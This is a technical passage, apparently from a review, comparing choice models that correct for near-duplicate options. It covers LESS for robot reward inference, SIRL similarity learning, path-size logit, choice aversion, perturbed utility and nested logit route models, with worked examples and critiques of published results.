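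On both measures, each model inferred rewards better from the demonstrations it had generated (p < 0.001). This is roughly what we should expect, since Bayesian inference works best on average when its model of the data is correct. But the simulation also shows that the difference between the models is large enough to matter for inference, and that using LESS on people who follow the softmax is a mistake too. It doesn't show which model real people follow, and for that Bobu and colleagues rely on the grid study.

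There were some exceptions to these averages. For one of the eight rewards, the softmax did better than LESS even on demonstrations drawn from LESS. In the set that Bobu and colleagues examine, most of the demonstrations lay in a sparse region and suggested, correctly, that the person wanted to avoid both objects. Two others lay in a denser region and suggested that she wanted to avoid only the top object. The softmax gave those two little weight and by luck reached the right answer, while LESS gave them more weight and remained uncertain.

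Another simulation tested what happens if the robot's model lacks some of the features people use to judge similarity. The researchers again drew demonstrations from LESS, but similarity now also depended on two features missing from the robot's model, the trajectory's average horizontal and vertical position. Neither feature affected the reward. LESS still inferred the true reward significantly better than the softmax on both measures (p < 0.001).

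Bobu and colleagues are cautious about this result. If a feature missing from the model made every trajectory look different to the person, all densities would be equal and she would behave as the softmax predicts, so the softmax would be the better model for inference. They also cannot tell whether LESS is insensitive to missing features or did well only because LESS had generated the data.

### Inference with a robot arm

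In a test with 12 volunteers, each person guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. They kept the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in the third. The robot inferred how much each person cared about three features, including the distance relevant to the task and the smoothness of the motion.

Nobody knew the volunteers' true rewards, so Bobu and colleagues measured how consistent the inferences were across random samples of trajectories. They computed the normaliser from ten different samples at each of five sizes: 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories. For each demonstration, they then calculated how much the ten posteriors differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

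In the laptop task, LESS was significantly steadier with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but the models did not differ significantly with 300 or 1,000. LESS was also steadier overall in the table task. In the task of keeping the mug away from the body, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations for this task were more ambiguous.

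LESS's advantage in small samples makes sense because the softmax under-learns whenever a sample happens to contain many trajectories close to the demonstration. LESS corrects for this by dividing the terms for those trajectories by a density that rises with their number. Large samples resemble one another, so both models give steadier results. Those results may still differ, because the softmax's depend on which trajectories the sampling program tends to draw.

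Steadiness is also a weak test of quality, because a program that ignored the demonstrations and always returned the same posterior would have been perfectly steady.

The result reversed when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations of a task to infer what the average person wanted. In the laptop task, the softmax was steadier than LESS with the smallest samples, and the difference disappeared as samples grew. They attribute this to the softmax's tendency to over-learn from isolated demonstrations. A single demonstration may be isolated in one sample and crowded in the next, so the softmax's inference from it varies widely. Among 12 demonstrations, at least one will nearly always be isolated, and it will dominate the inference. If each has a one in five chance of being isolated, the probability that at least one is isolated is 93%.

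In the left/right example, with ten trajectories on the right and a one-point difference between the sides, one left-hand demonstration counts as much under the softmax as almost nine right-hand ones. LESS would give them nearly equal influence, so its answer depends on all 12 people and on how the sample represents the region around each of them. The softmax may therefore be steadier because its answer depends mainly on fewer people, but it will be consistently wrong if the isolated ones are unusual. Bobu and colleagues say that they don't know which model was more accurate on the pooled data.

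### Who decides which trajectories are alike?

The main objection to LESS is that someone must specify the features used to measure similarity, which Bobu and colleagues list among its limitations. If relevant features are missing, different options look like copies, so left is treated as a copy of right when length is the only feature. Superfluous features make similar trajectories look more distinct. Each irrelevant feature in which two trajectories differ by one bandwidth multiplies their similarity by 0.61. Five such features reduce it to 0.08, so the three right-hand trajectories again count as almost separate options, and the probability of going left is 28%.

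Bobu and colleagues reply that a modeller without suitable features can always compare the trajectories themselves. The modeller then doesn't have to list features, but still has to decide what makes two trajectories similar. Suppose the modeller measures the distance between two walkers at each moment. If one follows the other down the same street ten seconds later, they stay about 14 metres apart. If they pass an obstacle at the same time on opposite sides, they may never be more than two metres apart. This measure would therefore treat passing on the left and passing on the right as more similar than two walks along the same route.

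Gul and colleagues, the economists whose rule inspired LESS, hold that attributes are subjective and that a modeller must derive them from what people choose, since a person who cares about colour will not treat a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates. They call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. They prove that, given a rich enough variety of options, choices determine the attributes and, up to scale, their values. LESS uses their formula, but the modeller supplies the attributes instead of deriving them from choices.

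For trajectories, this approach would require data on many different menus, and the grid study had only two. A similarity of about 0.63 among the right-hand paths best fits its results, but the sample was too small to rule out either 0 or 1.

In her thesis, Bobu presents LESS as an application of "human-aligned" features, which a robot learns from people instead of receiving from an engineer. The chapter no longer lists reliance on pre-specified features as a limitation. However, its experiments are the original ones, which used features that the researchers chose.

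### Learning similarity from people

One way to learn such features is to ask people directly which trajectories are alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three robot motions at a time and asked which two were most similar. They then trained a neural network to turn each motion into a short list of numbers, so that similar motions end up close together. If $A$ and $P$ are the two motions a person picked and $N$ is the one left over, the training minimises

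$$\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between the network's outputs and $\alpha$ is a margin. The penalty disappears once $N$ is further from $A$ than $P$ is by at least that margin. A second term does the same with $A$ and $P$ exchanged.

In a simulation of a robot arm, each motion consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people judged it by only four features, such as distance from a laptop. After 1,000 answers, the network's outputs predicted those features better than the outputs of networks trained on people's preferences or trained to compress and reconstruct the motions. The network's outputs also worked best for learning new people's rewards. After only 100 answers, they were no more useful for learning rewards than an untrained network's outputs.

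Ten people, most with a technical background, then each answered 100 similarity questions about motions that differed in two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The network trained on their answers predicted these features about twice as well as an untrained one. It also helped predict which motions people preferred, even for a person whose similarity answers were not used in training.

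The study also showed that similarity is hard to judge. Some participants' judgements changed with the angle from which they viewed the motion. Others struggled to decide which motions were closest when both features varied, so their answers may have reflected what they wanted as well as what they saw. The researchers also concede that they almost "engineered" the participants' idea of similarity by telling them which two features mattered.

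Bobu and colleagues used the learned features to fit rewards to pairwise preferences, not to correct for near-duplicates. A modeller who put them into LESS would still need a bandwidth. The answers record only which of two distances is greater, so multiplying all distances by ten would leave every answer the same. The scale of the network's outputs comes largely from the arbitrary margin $\alpha$. The modeller would also need to observe choices with and without the extra copies, as in the grid study, to find out how close two trajectories must be before people treat them as one option.

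## How do route-choice models correct for overlapping paths?

The similarity of two routes on a road map can be measured by how much road they share. Transport researchers have worked with this measure since the 1970s. They met the problem of near-duplicates early because a city contains an enormous number of routes, most of which overlap. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen, 2021) compares the number of possible routes through a large network, even without loops, to the number of atoms in the universe. A planner who uses a softmax over routes will forecast too much traffic on any road that many route variants share. *Perturbed utility stochastic traffic assignment* (2023) names the correlation between paths and the selection of which paths to include as the two main challenges in modelling route choice.

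In 1977, Carlos Daganzo and Yosef Sheffi proposed a model in which the more length two routes share, the more strongly their noise terms are correlated. With normally distributed noise, this is a probit model. Tinessa, Marzano and Papola (2021), in *Choice probabilities and correlations in closed-form route choice models*, use it as the benchmark for other models. Because the probit has no general formula for the choice probabilities, they needed a million random draws to calculate them on small test networks. Nested models, which correlate the noise within groups of routes, avoid this simulation. Path-size logit, choice aversion and perturbed utility route choice also avoid it, and they either keep the noise independent or don't use noise at all.

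### Path-size logit

Path-size logit keeps the softmax but lowers the weight of each path according to how much of it other paths also use. Moshe Ben-Akiva and colleagues introduced it in the late 1990s, and researchers still use it, for example in *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026). The probability of path $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta R(i)+\ln PS_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(j)+\ln PS_j}},\qquad PS_i=\sum_{a\in i}\frac{L_a}{L_i}\cdot\frac{1}{n_a}$$

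Here $L_a$ is the length of road $a$, $L_i$ is the length of the whole path, and $n_a$ is the number of listed paths that use road $a$. Each road adds to the path's size its share of the path's length, divided by the number of paths that use it. A path that shares no road has size 1, and each of $N$ identical paths has size $1/N$, so together they count as one. Many versions multiply $\ln PS_i$ by a coefficient that the modeller estimates from data, and the model reduces to the plain softmax when that coefficient is zero.

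In the three-path network, let $\theta$ again be the fraction of each overlapping path that it does not share. Each overlapping path has size $(1-\theta)/2+\theta$, or $(1+\theta)/2$, and the separate path has size 1. With equal returns, the separate path's probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+2\cdot\frac{1+\theta}{2}}=\frac{1}{2+\theta}$$

This falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as the overlap disappears. The attribute rule, the economic theory behind LESS, gave the same answer when the attributes were roads. The two models agree whenever all the listed paths are equally long and equally good. But path-size logit doesn't make a longer route more attractive, because it uses length only to measure overlap and uses the return to measure how good the route is.

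The correction also helps with the open square from the earlier example, where 70 shortest paths competed with one covered passage of the same length. The path sizes of a group of equally long paths add up to the total length of road in the group divided by the length of one path, however many paths there are. The square has 40 segments and each path uses eight, so the square counts as five paths, and the passage gets a share of 1/6 instead of 1/71. Halving the grid's step size raises the square's count to nine and lowers the passage's share to 1/10. The share still depends on the step size, but far less than in the softmax.

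A path's size depends on all the paths the modeller lists, even those that nobody would take. Suppose two separate paths are equally good, and the modeller adds a detour that shares 80% of the second path but is five points worse. The second path's size falls from 1 to 0.6, so at $\beta=1$ the first path's share rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The same kind of error occurred in LESS when a poor trajectory raised the density of a good one near it.

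Path-size logit also mispredicts when a path becomes worse but stays on the list. Suppose the two overlapping paths share nearly all their length, and roadworks make one of the branches so slow that nobody takes it. Its travellers should move to the other branch, and the separate path should keep its half of the traffic. But the path using the other branch still has a size of about one half, so the model gives the separate path two thirds. If the modeller deletes the slow path, the prediction returns to one half. Path sizes stay fixed as long as the list does, so a change in one path's return scales all the other probabilities by the same factor, as IIA requires. When Fosgerau and colleagues raised the cost of one branch by 10% on a similar network, path-size logit increased the shares of the path overlapping it and the separate path by 5.6% each.

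Later variants try to fix this. Duncan and colleagues published an adaptive version in 2020, which Knies and colleagues describe. In it, a path reduces another path's size only in proportion to its own probability of being chosen, so a detour or blocked branch that nobody takes has almost no effect. But every path's probability then depends on the others, so the modeller must solve for all of them together instead of using a formula.

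### A penalty for the number of exits

Knies and colleagues object that path-size corrections have no basis in how travellers decide. Their alternative starts from the recursive logit, where each extra exit makes a junction more valuable, and subtracts a penalty for having to choose. They base the penalty on choice overload, the idea that having more options can make people less satisfied or less willing to choose. With $\beta=1$, the value of a junction $s$ with $n(s)$ exits becomes

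$$V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{r(s,a)+V(s')}-\kappa\log n(s)$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures *choice aversion*, and the penalty applies at every junction after the start. When $\kappa$ is 0, the model is the ordinary recursive logit. When $\kappa$ is 1, the log of a sum becomes the log of an average, so an extra exit raises a junction's value only if it is better than the average of the existing exits.

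In the three-path network, the fork after the shared road has two exits, so each overlapping path loses $\kappa\log 2$ points. The separate path then has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+2\cdot 2^{-\kappa}}=\frac{1}{1+2^{1-\kappa}}$$

This is 1/3 at $\kappa=0$, 1/2 at $\kappa=1$ and 2/3 at $\kappa=2$. It does not depend on the overlap $\theta$, so two paths that part after a few metres receive the same correction as two that share 99% of their length. But the correction depends on the direction of travel. On the way back, the branches leave the start as separate roads and merge later, so there is no penalty and each path has probability 1/3. Ziebart and colleagues objected to the same dependence in the best-continuation model.

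Counting exits can also make the model violate regularity. Suppose one of the two branches is two points worse than the other. At $\kappa=1$ the poor branch lowers the average at the fork, and the separate path gets 64%. If the city closes the poor branch, the separate path's share falls to 50%, even though travellers have only lost an option. Knies and colleagues present such violations as an advantage, because planners may need to predict them. In one of their examples, removing the second-best of three roads at one junction lowers the share of every path through another junction by about 8%. This could happen if people avoid complicated junctions. But the model makes the same prediction for a side street on the map that no traveller has ever considered.

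The main advantages are that the modeller doesn't need a list of paths and that the backward recursion still works, because the penalty is a sum of terms along the route.

Knies and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from 1,832 GPS-recorded car trips in Borlänge, a Swedish city whose network has 7,459 links. They compared the model with a plain recursive logit and with a *link-size* correction, which uses the expected traffic on each link to approximate overlap. A lower number in the second column means a better fit.

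| Model | Average negative log-likelihood per trip | Estimation time |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 5.648 | 0.8 minutes |
| With choice aversion | 5.627 | 1.4 minutes |
| With link size | 4.874 | 62 minutes |
| With both | 4.978 | 86 minutes |

The estimate of $\kappa$ was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04, so the data clearly favour some penalty, but a small one. At this value, the separate path in the three-path network has a 36% probability, barely more than the third it has under softmax. Adding choice aversion makes a typical trip only about 2% more probable under the model, whereas adding link size makes it more than twice as probable.

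With both corrections in the model, the estimate of $\kappa$ rose to 0.62, but this figure is doubtful. The combined model includes the link-size model as the special case $\kappa=0$, so its best fit cannot be worse than the link-size model's, but the reported fit is worse. The estimation probably stopped before reaching the best fit. Knies and colleagues tested the models on 20 random samples of held-out trips and found that link size and choice aversion performed about equally well. That is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the table, since one extra parameter should not overfit 1,832 trips so badly.

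A positive $\kappa$ is also weak evidence of choice aversion, because the model included only travel time and a constant for each link. Junctions with many exits tend to have traffic lights, queues and awkward turns. Drivers who dislike busy junctions would produce a similar estimate, whether or not they treat overlapping routes as one option.

### Spreading flow over roads

Perturbed utility route choice replaces the softmax instead of correcting it. The softmax's entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over many *paths*, whereas the perturbed utility model rewards spreading it over many *roads*. Let $x_e$ be the probability that a trip uses link $e$, also called the flow on that link. The traveller chooses the flows that minimise

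$$\sum_e c_e x_e+\sum_e l_e F(x_e)$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of the link, $l_e$ is its length, and $F$ is a convex function such as $x^2$. One unit of flow must leave the origin and reach the destination, and at every junction in between, the flow in must equal the flow out. Because $F$ is convex, it costs less to use two roads half the time than one road all the time. If two paths share a road, dividing the traffic between them brings no relief on that road, so a near-copy of a path offers little extra variety.

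*Convex Duality in Perturbed Utility Route Choice* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers arrived at the same general form in 2020, as a way to make predictions less extreme.

The three-path network shows how the coupling works. All paths cost the same, so only the second sum matters. If the separate path has probability $p$, then with $F(x)=x^2$ and paths of length 1, the traveller minimises

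$$p^2+(1-\theta)(1-p)^2+2\theta\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2$$

The three terms come from the separate path, the shared road and the two branches. The minimum is at $p=(2-\theta)/(4-\theta)$, which also moves from 1/2 to 1/3 as the overlap disappears. The table compares the separate path's share under each model.

| Unshared fraction $\theta$ | Plain softmax | Path-size logit | Choice aversion, $\kappa=1$ | Perturbed utility, $F=x^2$ | Probit benchmark |
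|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

When costs are equal and $F=x^2$, the flow divides as an electric current would between wires whose resistance is proportional to their length. Between the square and the covered passage, the passage gets 21% of the flow, or about 15% if the modeller halves the grid's steps. Both figures are a little higher than path-size logit gives.

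The perturbed utility model differs most from path-size logit when costs change. When Fosgerau and colleagues made one branch 10% more expensive, the model raised the share of the other overlapping path by 19% and that of the separate path by only 5%. Travellers who leave the expensive branch mostly switch to the path that overlaps with it, as one would expect.

Unlike the softmax, the model can also give a road exactly zero flow, because the functions used for $F$ have zero slope at zero flow and so create no incentive to send a small amount of flow along a poor road.

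The 2021 paper wrongly claims that all routes in the model are substitutes, meaning that improving one route never raises the share of another. Its proof treats certain sums as negative although all their terms are positive. Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity analysis of the perturbed utility stochastic traffic equilibrium*, found counterexamples and corrected the result. Suppose routes A and B share no road, route C uses the first half of A and the second half of B, and route D is separate from all of them. If A improves slightly, some travellers switch from C to A. This leaves fewer travellers on the second half of B, so B's share can rise too. A softmax with fixed corrections cannot produce this pattern, and it is unclear whether real travellers behave this way.

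### Traffic data for the perturbed utility model

Fosgerau and colleagues fitted the model to 1,337,096 GPS-recorded trips between 8,046 pairs of places in greater Copenhagen, on a network of 30,773 links. They averaged the trips for each pair to estimate the flows, then fitted the model's nine parameters by linear regression. The predicted total flow on each link explained 94% of the variation in the observed flows. This is a good fit, but the predictions use the observed number of trips between each pair of places. Any sensible model with that information would predict heavy traffic on the main roads, so the fit is little evidence of how well the model handles overlap.

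Averaging requires the analyst to discard pairs of places with few trips. In *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026), Fosgerau, Nielsen and colleagues developed a method that uses each trip separately. They applied it to 18,019 trips by 574 people on the Danish national network, which has 98,503 links. Estimation took about ten minutes on a 64-core computer. The estimates imply that drivers value their time at 220 kroner an hour, close to their average after-tax wage, which the researchers calculated to be 235 kroner.

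The researchers then fitted the model to four fifths of the trips at a time and tested it on the rest. On average, 65% of the predicted flow was on the route the driver took. The predictions also explained 99% of the variation in route length and 92% in travel time, although much of this must come from knowing where each trip began and ended.

In the same test, an average of only 81% of the links on a driver's route had any predicted flow. The method assumes that the predicted flow on a link is the probability that a trip uses it, so no driver should use a link with zero flow. If this assumption is taken literally, the data contradict the model on about a fifth of the links in a typical trip. Differences between drivers that the model leaves out could explain some of these cases, as could GPS errors.

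Zero flows also rule out the usual way of fitting choice models, which is to make the observed trips as probable as possible. A trip over a zero-flow link has probability zero, so a single such trip makes the probability of the whole sample zero. In simulations, this method broke down in 25% of samples of 200 trips and in every sample of 10,000 or more. The new method can handle such trips because it fits parameters by bringing predicted flows close to the observed routes.

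### What each model requires and can represent

| | Path-size logit | Choice aversion | Perturbed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller specifies | A list of paths and the length of each road | The network, including every exit | The network, road lengths and the function $F$ |
| The computer calculates | One formula over the listed paths | A backward recursion for each destination | A convex optimisation for each origin and destination |
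| Correction depends on shared length | Yes | No | Yes |
| If one path gets worse, its near-copies gain most | No | No | Yes |
| Some routes have zero probability | Only if the modeller leaves them off the list | No | Yes |
| Gives the probability of a whole path | Yes | Yes | Only with a further assumption |

In their August 2026 review, Tran and colleagues find the perturbed utility approach especially attractive for predicting total traffic or how travellers substitute between overlapping routes, but they do not name a single best model. Path-based models make it easy to calculate the probability of an observed route. Recursive models describe an individual's choice at each junction, but they must be solved again for every destination.

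The last row of the table matters for inferring what one person wants. Tran and colleagues explain that different sets of path probabilities can produce the same flow on every link. Suppose a walker passes two forks in a row and goes left half the time at each. The flows are the same whether she decides afresh at each fork or always repeats her first choice. Fosgerau and colleagues simulate individual trips by assuming that travellers choose each exit from a junction with probability proportional to its flow, regardless of how they got there. An observer therefore cannot use such a model to infer whether the walker had a plan for the whole trip.

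None of these traffic studies fits all three models to the same trips, so they don't show which model describes drivers best. Tracking the same drivers before and after a road closure would be a more informative test, because the models' predictions differ most on where displaced traffic goes.

All three models also need a map that already shows which routes overlap. If the modeller draws the paths on either side of a flower bed as two separate links from start to finish, the paths share no road, and each model counts them as two full options. Similarly, if the $N$ right-hand trajectories in the left/right example separate at the first step, each model still gives the left trajectory a probability of $1/(N+1)$. Someone must first decide that nearby footpaths count as one road. Mapmakers have decided this for cars, but nobody has for a person crossing an open square or for the movements of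 a robot arm.

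## Can a model choose the plan first and the details second?

A softmax over complete routes treats the choice of a district and the choice of a footpath in the same way. *Nested logit* instead models a person as first choosing a kind of plan, such as passing the obstacle on the right, and then choosing one of the trajectories that carry it out. Moshe Ben-Akiva proposed the model in 1973, and by 1998 researchers had adapted it to routes, according to *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018).

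### The scaled log-sum

The modeller begins by sorting the trajectories into groups. A parameter $\lambda$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how far the members of a group count as separate options. The probability of choosing group $g$, and then trajectory $\xi$ within it, is

$$P(g)\;\propto\;\Big(\sum_{\xi'\in g}e^{\beta R(\xi')/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda},\qquad P(\xi\mid g)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)/\lambda}}{\sum_{\xi'\in g}e^{\beta R(\xi')/\lambda}}$$

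The logarithm of the group's weight is $\lambda$ times a log-sum. A group of $N$ equally good members has $N^\lambda$ times the weight of a single member, so the bonus for copies shrinks from $(\log N)/\beta$ to $\lambda(\log N)/\beta$.

In the three-path network, the two overlapping paths form one group and the separate path forms another. With equal returns, the separate path has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}$$

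At $\lambda=1$, this is one third, as in the plain softmax. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, it rises to one half, and the group counts as one option.

The formula doesn't contain the overlap, so the modeller has to choose $\lambda$ or estimate it. In the noise interpretation, the noise terms of two members of a group have correlation $1-\lambda^2$. The probit model of Daganzo and Sheffi sets this correlation equal to the fraction of road that two paths share. If each overlapping path has an unshared fraction $\theta$, setting $\lambda=\sqrt\theta$ gives the same correlation. The separate path is then chosen with probability 0.45, 0.38 and 0.34 when $\theta$ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which matches the probit to two decimal places.

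Nested logit also predicts more sensible reactions to a change. Suppose $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, and roadworks make one of the overlapping paths a point worse. The other overlapping path rises from 27% to 49%, while the separate path rises only from 46% to 50%. In the plain softmax, both would rise from 33% to 42%. A path that nobody would take adds almost nothing to its group's sum, so it doesn't lower the weight of similar good paths, which it did in LESS and path-size logit.

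IIA still holds within a group, since the odds between two members depend only on their own returns. It also holds between two groups when the change happens in a third. It fails for two trajectories in different groups when one of those groups gains or loses a member, as in the case of the two buses and the car.

Inference improves too. In the earlier example, an observer watched a walker pass an obstacle that had one trajectory on its left and three on its right. With the three in one group and $\lambda=0.25$, the observer's belief that the walker prefers left after seeing her go left is 0.76, and the corresponding belief for right is 0.71. The plain softmax gave 0.81 and 0.63, and both would be 0.73 if copies did not count. A $\lambda$ of about 0.25 also best fits the grid study's small sample.

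### What one parameter cannot do

If $\lambda$ is above zero, adding copies of a path still raises its group's share. If all 70 paths across the open square form one group and $\lambda=0.25$, the covered passage gets 26%. Halving the length of the grid's steps cuts the passage's share to 9%. To keep the share at 26%, a modeller would have to lower $\lambda$ to 0.11. So an estimate of $\lambda$ applies only to the grid used to make it.

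A more awkward problem is that $\lambda$ not only limits the bonus for copies but also sharpens the choice within the group, because returns there are divided by $\lambda$. At $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a walker would choose between two sides of a flower bed as if $\beta$ were 10. If one side is half a minute quicker, she takes it with odds of about 150 to 1. But people may well take more care over which district they walk through than over which side of a flower bed they pass.

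To describe such a person, the modeller would need a $\lambda$ above 1, which makes copies count for more than they do in the plain softmax. Copies can even make each other more likely to be chosen. Suppose a path competes with a separate one that has ten times its weight, so its probability is 9%. With $\lambda=2$, adding an equally good copy to its group raises the original path's probability to 14%. This violates regularity, as the attraction effect does, and it rules out the usual explanation based on shared noise for these returns. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) explains the standard restriction on the scales by noting that the covariance of two noise terms in a group is the variance of the noise they share, which cannot be negative.

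A model can avoid this conflict by dropping the log-sum. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, study a more general model in which the value of a group can be any positive function of its available members. A modeller could set each group's value to that of its best member and let people choose with some randomness within the group. The number of copies would then not affect the choice of group.

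### Groups built from forks

In a road network, nobody can list all the paths, let alone sort them. The *nested recursive logit*, which Tien Mai, Mogens Fosgerau and Emma Frejinger introduced in 2015, builds the correlation into the step-by-step calculation instead. The ordinary recursive logit uses the same noise scale, $1/\beta$, at every junction. The nested version gives each junction $s$ its own scale $\mu_s$:

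$$V(s)=\mu_s\log\sum_a e^{[r(s,a)+V(s')]/\mu_s}$$

If the scale in the three-path network is 1 at the start and $\lambda$ at the fork after the shared road, the fork is worth $\theta+\lambda\log 2$. The shared road adds $1-\theta$, so taking it is worth $1+\lambda\log 2$ in total, while the separate path is worth 1. The separate path therefore has probability $1/(1+2^\lambda)$, the same as if the modeller had grouped the other two paths by hand.

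IIA between whole paths fails because the junction values along a path no longer cancel. Each value appears twice, divided by a different scale each time, so the path's probability keeps a term that depends on the other routes through that junction.

Knies and colleagues contrast this scale, which changes the shape of a junction's value, with their own penalty for choice, which changes its level. Neither model corrects for the overlap on the way back, when the branches merge at a point with only one exit. Mai's 2016 recursive cross-nested logit can also correlate the exits from a single junction, which would let a modeller group the two branches in that direction too.

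Varying the scales makes the model much slower to estimate. With several scales, the equations for the values are no longer linear, so the computer has to solve them by repeated approximation for every set of parameters it tries. Zimmermann and Frejinger list reported times for a bicycle network with 42,384 links, where the ordinary recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours, although it had only one more parameter. On a car network with 7,459 links, the nested version took 30 hours and the cross-nested one 72. They warn that hardware, data and programming all affect such figures. Estimation happens only once, but the slower calculation of values also makes prediction slower.

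There is some evidence that the extra flexibility helps. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (Tran and Mai, 2023) models people who choose several items at once. It represents each possible set of items as a path through a network without loops, so sets that share items overlap as routes do. On the paper's real datasets, the nested recursive logit fitted both the estimation data and held-out data better than the ordinary recursive logit. The items were not roads, so this result supports the method more than any claim about travellers.

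### Outlines and their execution

In robotics, the outline of a plan is a natural way to define the groups. A planning program for a robot arm typically finds an outline first, such as "pick up the mug, put it on the coaster", and then works out grasps and motions that carry it out. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use this division to infer, from one to three demonstrations, what a person is trying to teach a robot. They assume that the person chooses an outline by one softmax and a motion by another.

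In the current version of their model, a motion $\tau$ within outline $o$ has a weight of $e^{-\beta_{\text{traj}}C(\tau)}$, where $C$ is its cost, for instance its length. $Z(o)$ is the average weight over the motions that the planning program proposes for the outline, with failed motions counting as zero. The outline's score and probability are

$$F(o)=-\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{traj}}}\log Z(o),\qquad P(o)\;\propto\;e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}}F(o)}=Z(o)^{\beta_{\text{plan}}/\beta_{\text{traj}}}$$

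This is nested logit with $\lambda=\beta_{\text{plan}}/\beta_{\text{traj}}$, except that an average replaces the sum.

Because $Z$ is an average, it would stay the same if the program proposed every motion twice, whereas a sum would double. But an outline still becomes more probable when good executions make up a larger share of its proposals. Suppose 60% of the proposed motions succeed for one outline and only 6% for another, and all the successful motions are equally good. With equal $\beta$s, the first outline is ten times as probable. If $\beta_{\text{plan}}$ is half of $\beta_{\text{traj}}$, it is about three times as probable, and if it is double, a hundred times. Zandonati and colleagues intend this effect, because they expect people to prefer plans that are easy to execute.

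An earlier version of the model scored each outline by the lowest-cost motion found and treated all successful motions as equally likely. In principle, this removes the bonus, but a program that tries 20 motions for an outline for which 6% of motions succeed has a 29% chance of finding none that works, so hard outlines would still be at a disadvantage.

Using an average also makes the program's way of proposing motions act as a reference measure. Zandonati and colleagues found this problem with a mug that had to stay upright. A program told to keep the mug upright proposes mostly upright motions, so the requirement looks easy to meet, and an upright mug in the demonstration looks like weak evidence that the person intended it. They correct for this by generating motions under a looser instruction and measuring what share meets the stricter one. If one in 50 ordinary placements kept the mug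 upright, seeing an upright one would count 50 times more strongly for the stricter instruction. They describe the resulting ratios as approximations that depend on the algorithm.

In their tests, a model that processes images and text proposed short programs to explain a demonstration, and the two-level softmax scored them. The first set had 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, such as moving all red objects to a corner. The comparison method used the same kind of model without the scoring. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which the robot did the task correctly.

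| Tasks and demonstrations | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| With conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The method identified the intended task in three of four longer tasks with a real robot arm. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's aim in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scoring. These figures come from checking the plans in reconstructed scenes. When the arm carried the plans out, dropped objects caused further failures.

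The gains show that it helps to ask how sensible a demonstration would be under each explanation. They don't show that two softmaxes are better than one, because the experiments didn't test a model with just one softmax over motions, or a score based on the optimal motion.

Near-duplicates can also reappear among the outlines. An outline lists specific objects in order, so moving three boxes to a shelf one at a time produces six outlines. If carrying all three on a tray is equally good but has only one outline, the upper softmax gives it a probability of one seventh. Avoiding this would require someone to group the outlines as well.

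### Reading the groups off choices

The modeller usually chooses the groups from experience, and Kovach and Tserenjigmid warn that a wrong grouping leads to systematically wrong predictions. They propose inferring the groups from people's choices instead. IIA still holds within a group, so they group two options together if the odds between them stay the same on every menu.

In the three-path network with $\lambda=0.25$, closing the separate path leaves the odds between the two overlapping paths at 1:1. Closing one overlapping path changes the odds between the separate path and the remaining overlapping path from 1.68:1 to 1:1. An analyst who saw both closures could identify which two paths form the group. The analyst could also calculate $\lambda$, because the odds change by a factor of $2^{1-\lambda}$.

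Kovach and Tserenjigmid give a general condition under which choices fit a two-stage model that picks a group first and then a member of it. They call two options *revealed categorically similar* if IIA holds between them, meaning that the odds between them are the same on every menu containing both. The condition is that adding a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged whenever it is similar to both or to neither. They prove that, if there are at least three mutually dissimilar options, choices satisfy this condition exactly when they fit the two-stage model, and that the groups are then unique apart from degenerate cases.

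Those degenerate cases show that "similar" has a technical meaning here. Suppose the options are a car, a bicycle and two buses. If only the buses form a group, changing the menu does not affect the odds between the car and the bicycle. The method therefore groups the car with the bicycle, although they have little in common. This does not affect the predictions, because a group with $\lambda=1$ behaves like separate options. But the groups reflect how options compete on the menus in the data, which may differ from how similar people would consider them.

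With real data, odds vary by chance, so IIA never holds exactly. The proposed algorithm measures how much the log-odds of each pair of options vary across menus, and treats the pair as similar if the variation is below a threshold. Raising the threshold gives a series of candidate groupings. The algorithm discards any in which A is similar to B and B to C, but A is not similar to C. This leaves at most as many candidates as there are options, so with seven options it compares at most seven of the 877 possible groupings. It then picks the candidate with the smallest violations of IIA within and between groups.

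In a simulation with six options in two groups of three, the method found the right groups in every trial when the errors in the choice frequencies were small, and in 391 of 400 trials when the errors were largest. However, the simulation used all 57 menus that contain at least two of the six options. Even the largest errors correspond roughly to sampling noise from several hundred choices per menu, so a comparable experiment on people would need tens of thousands of choices. The grid study had 77 choices from two menus. With 20 trajectories, there would be more than a million menus.

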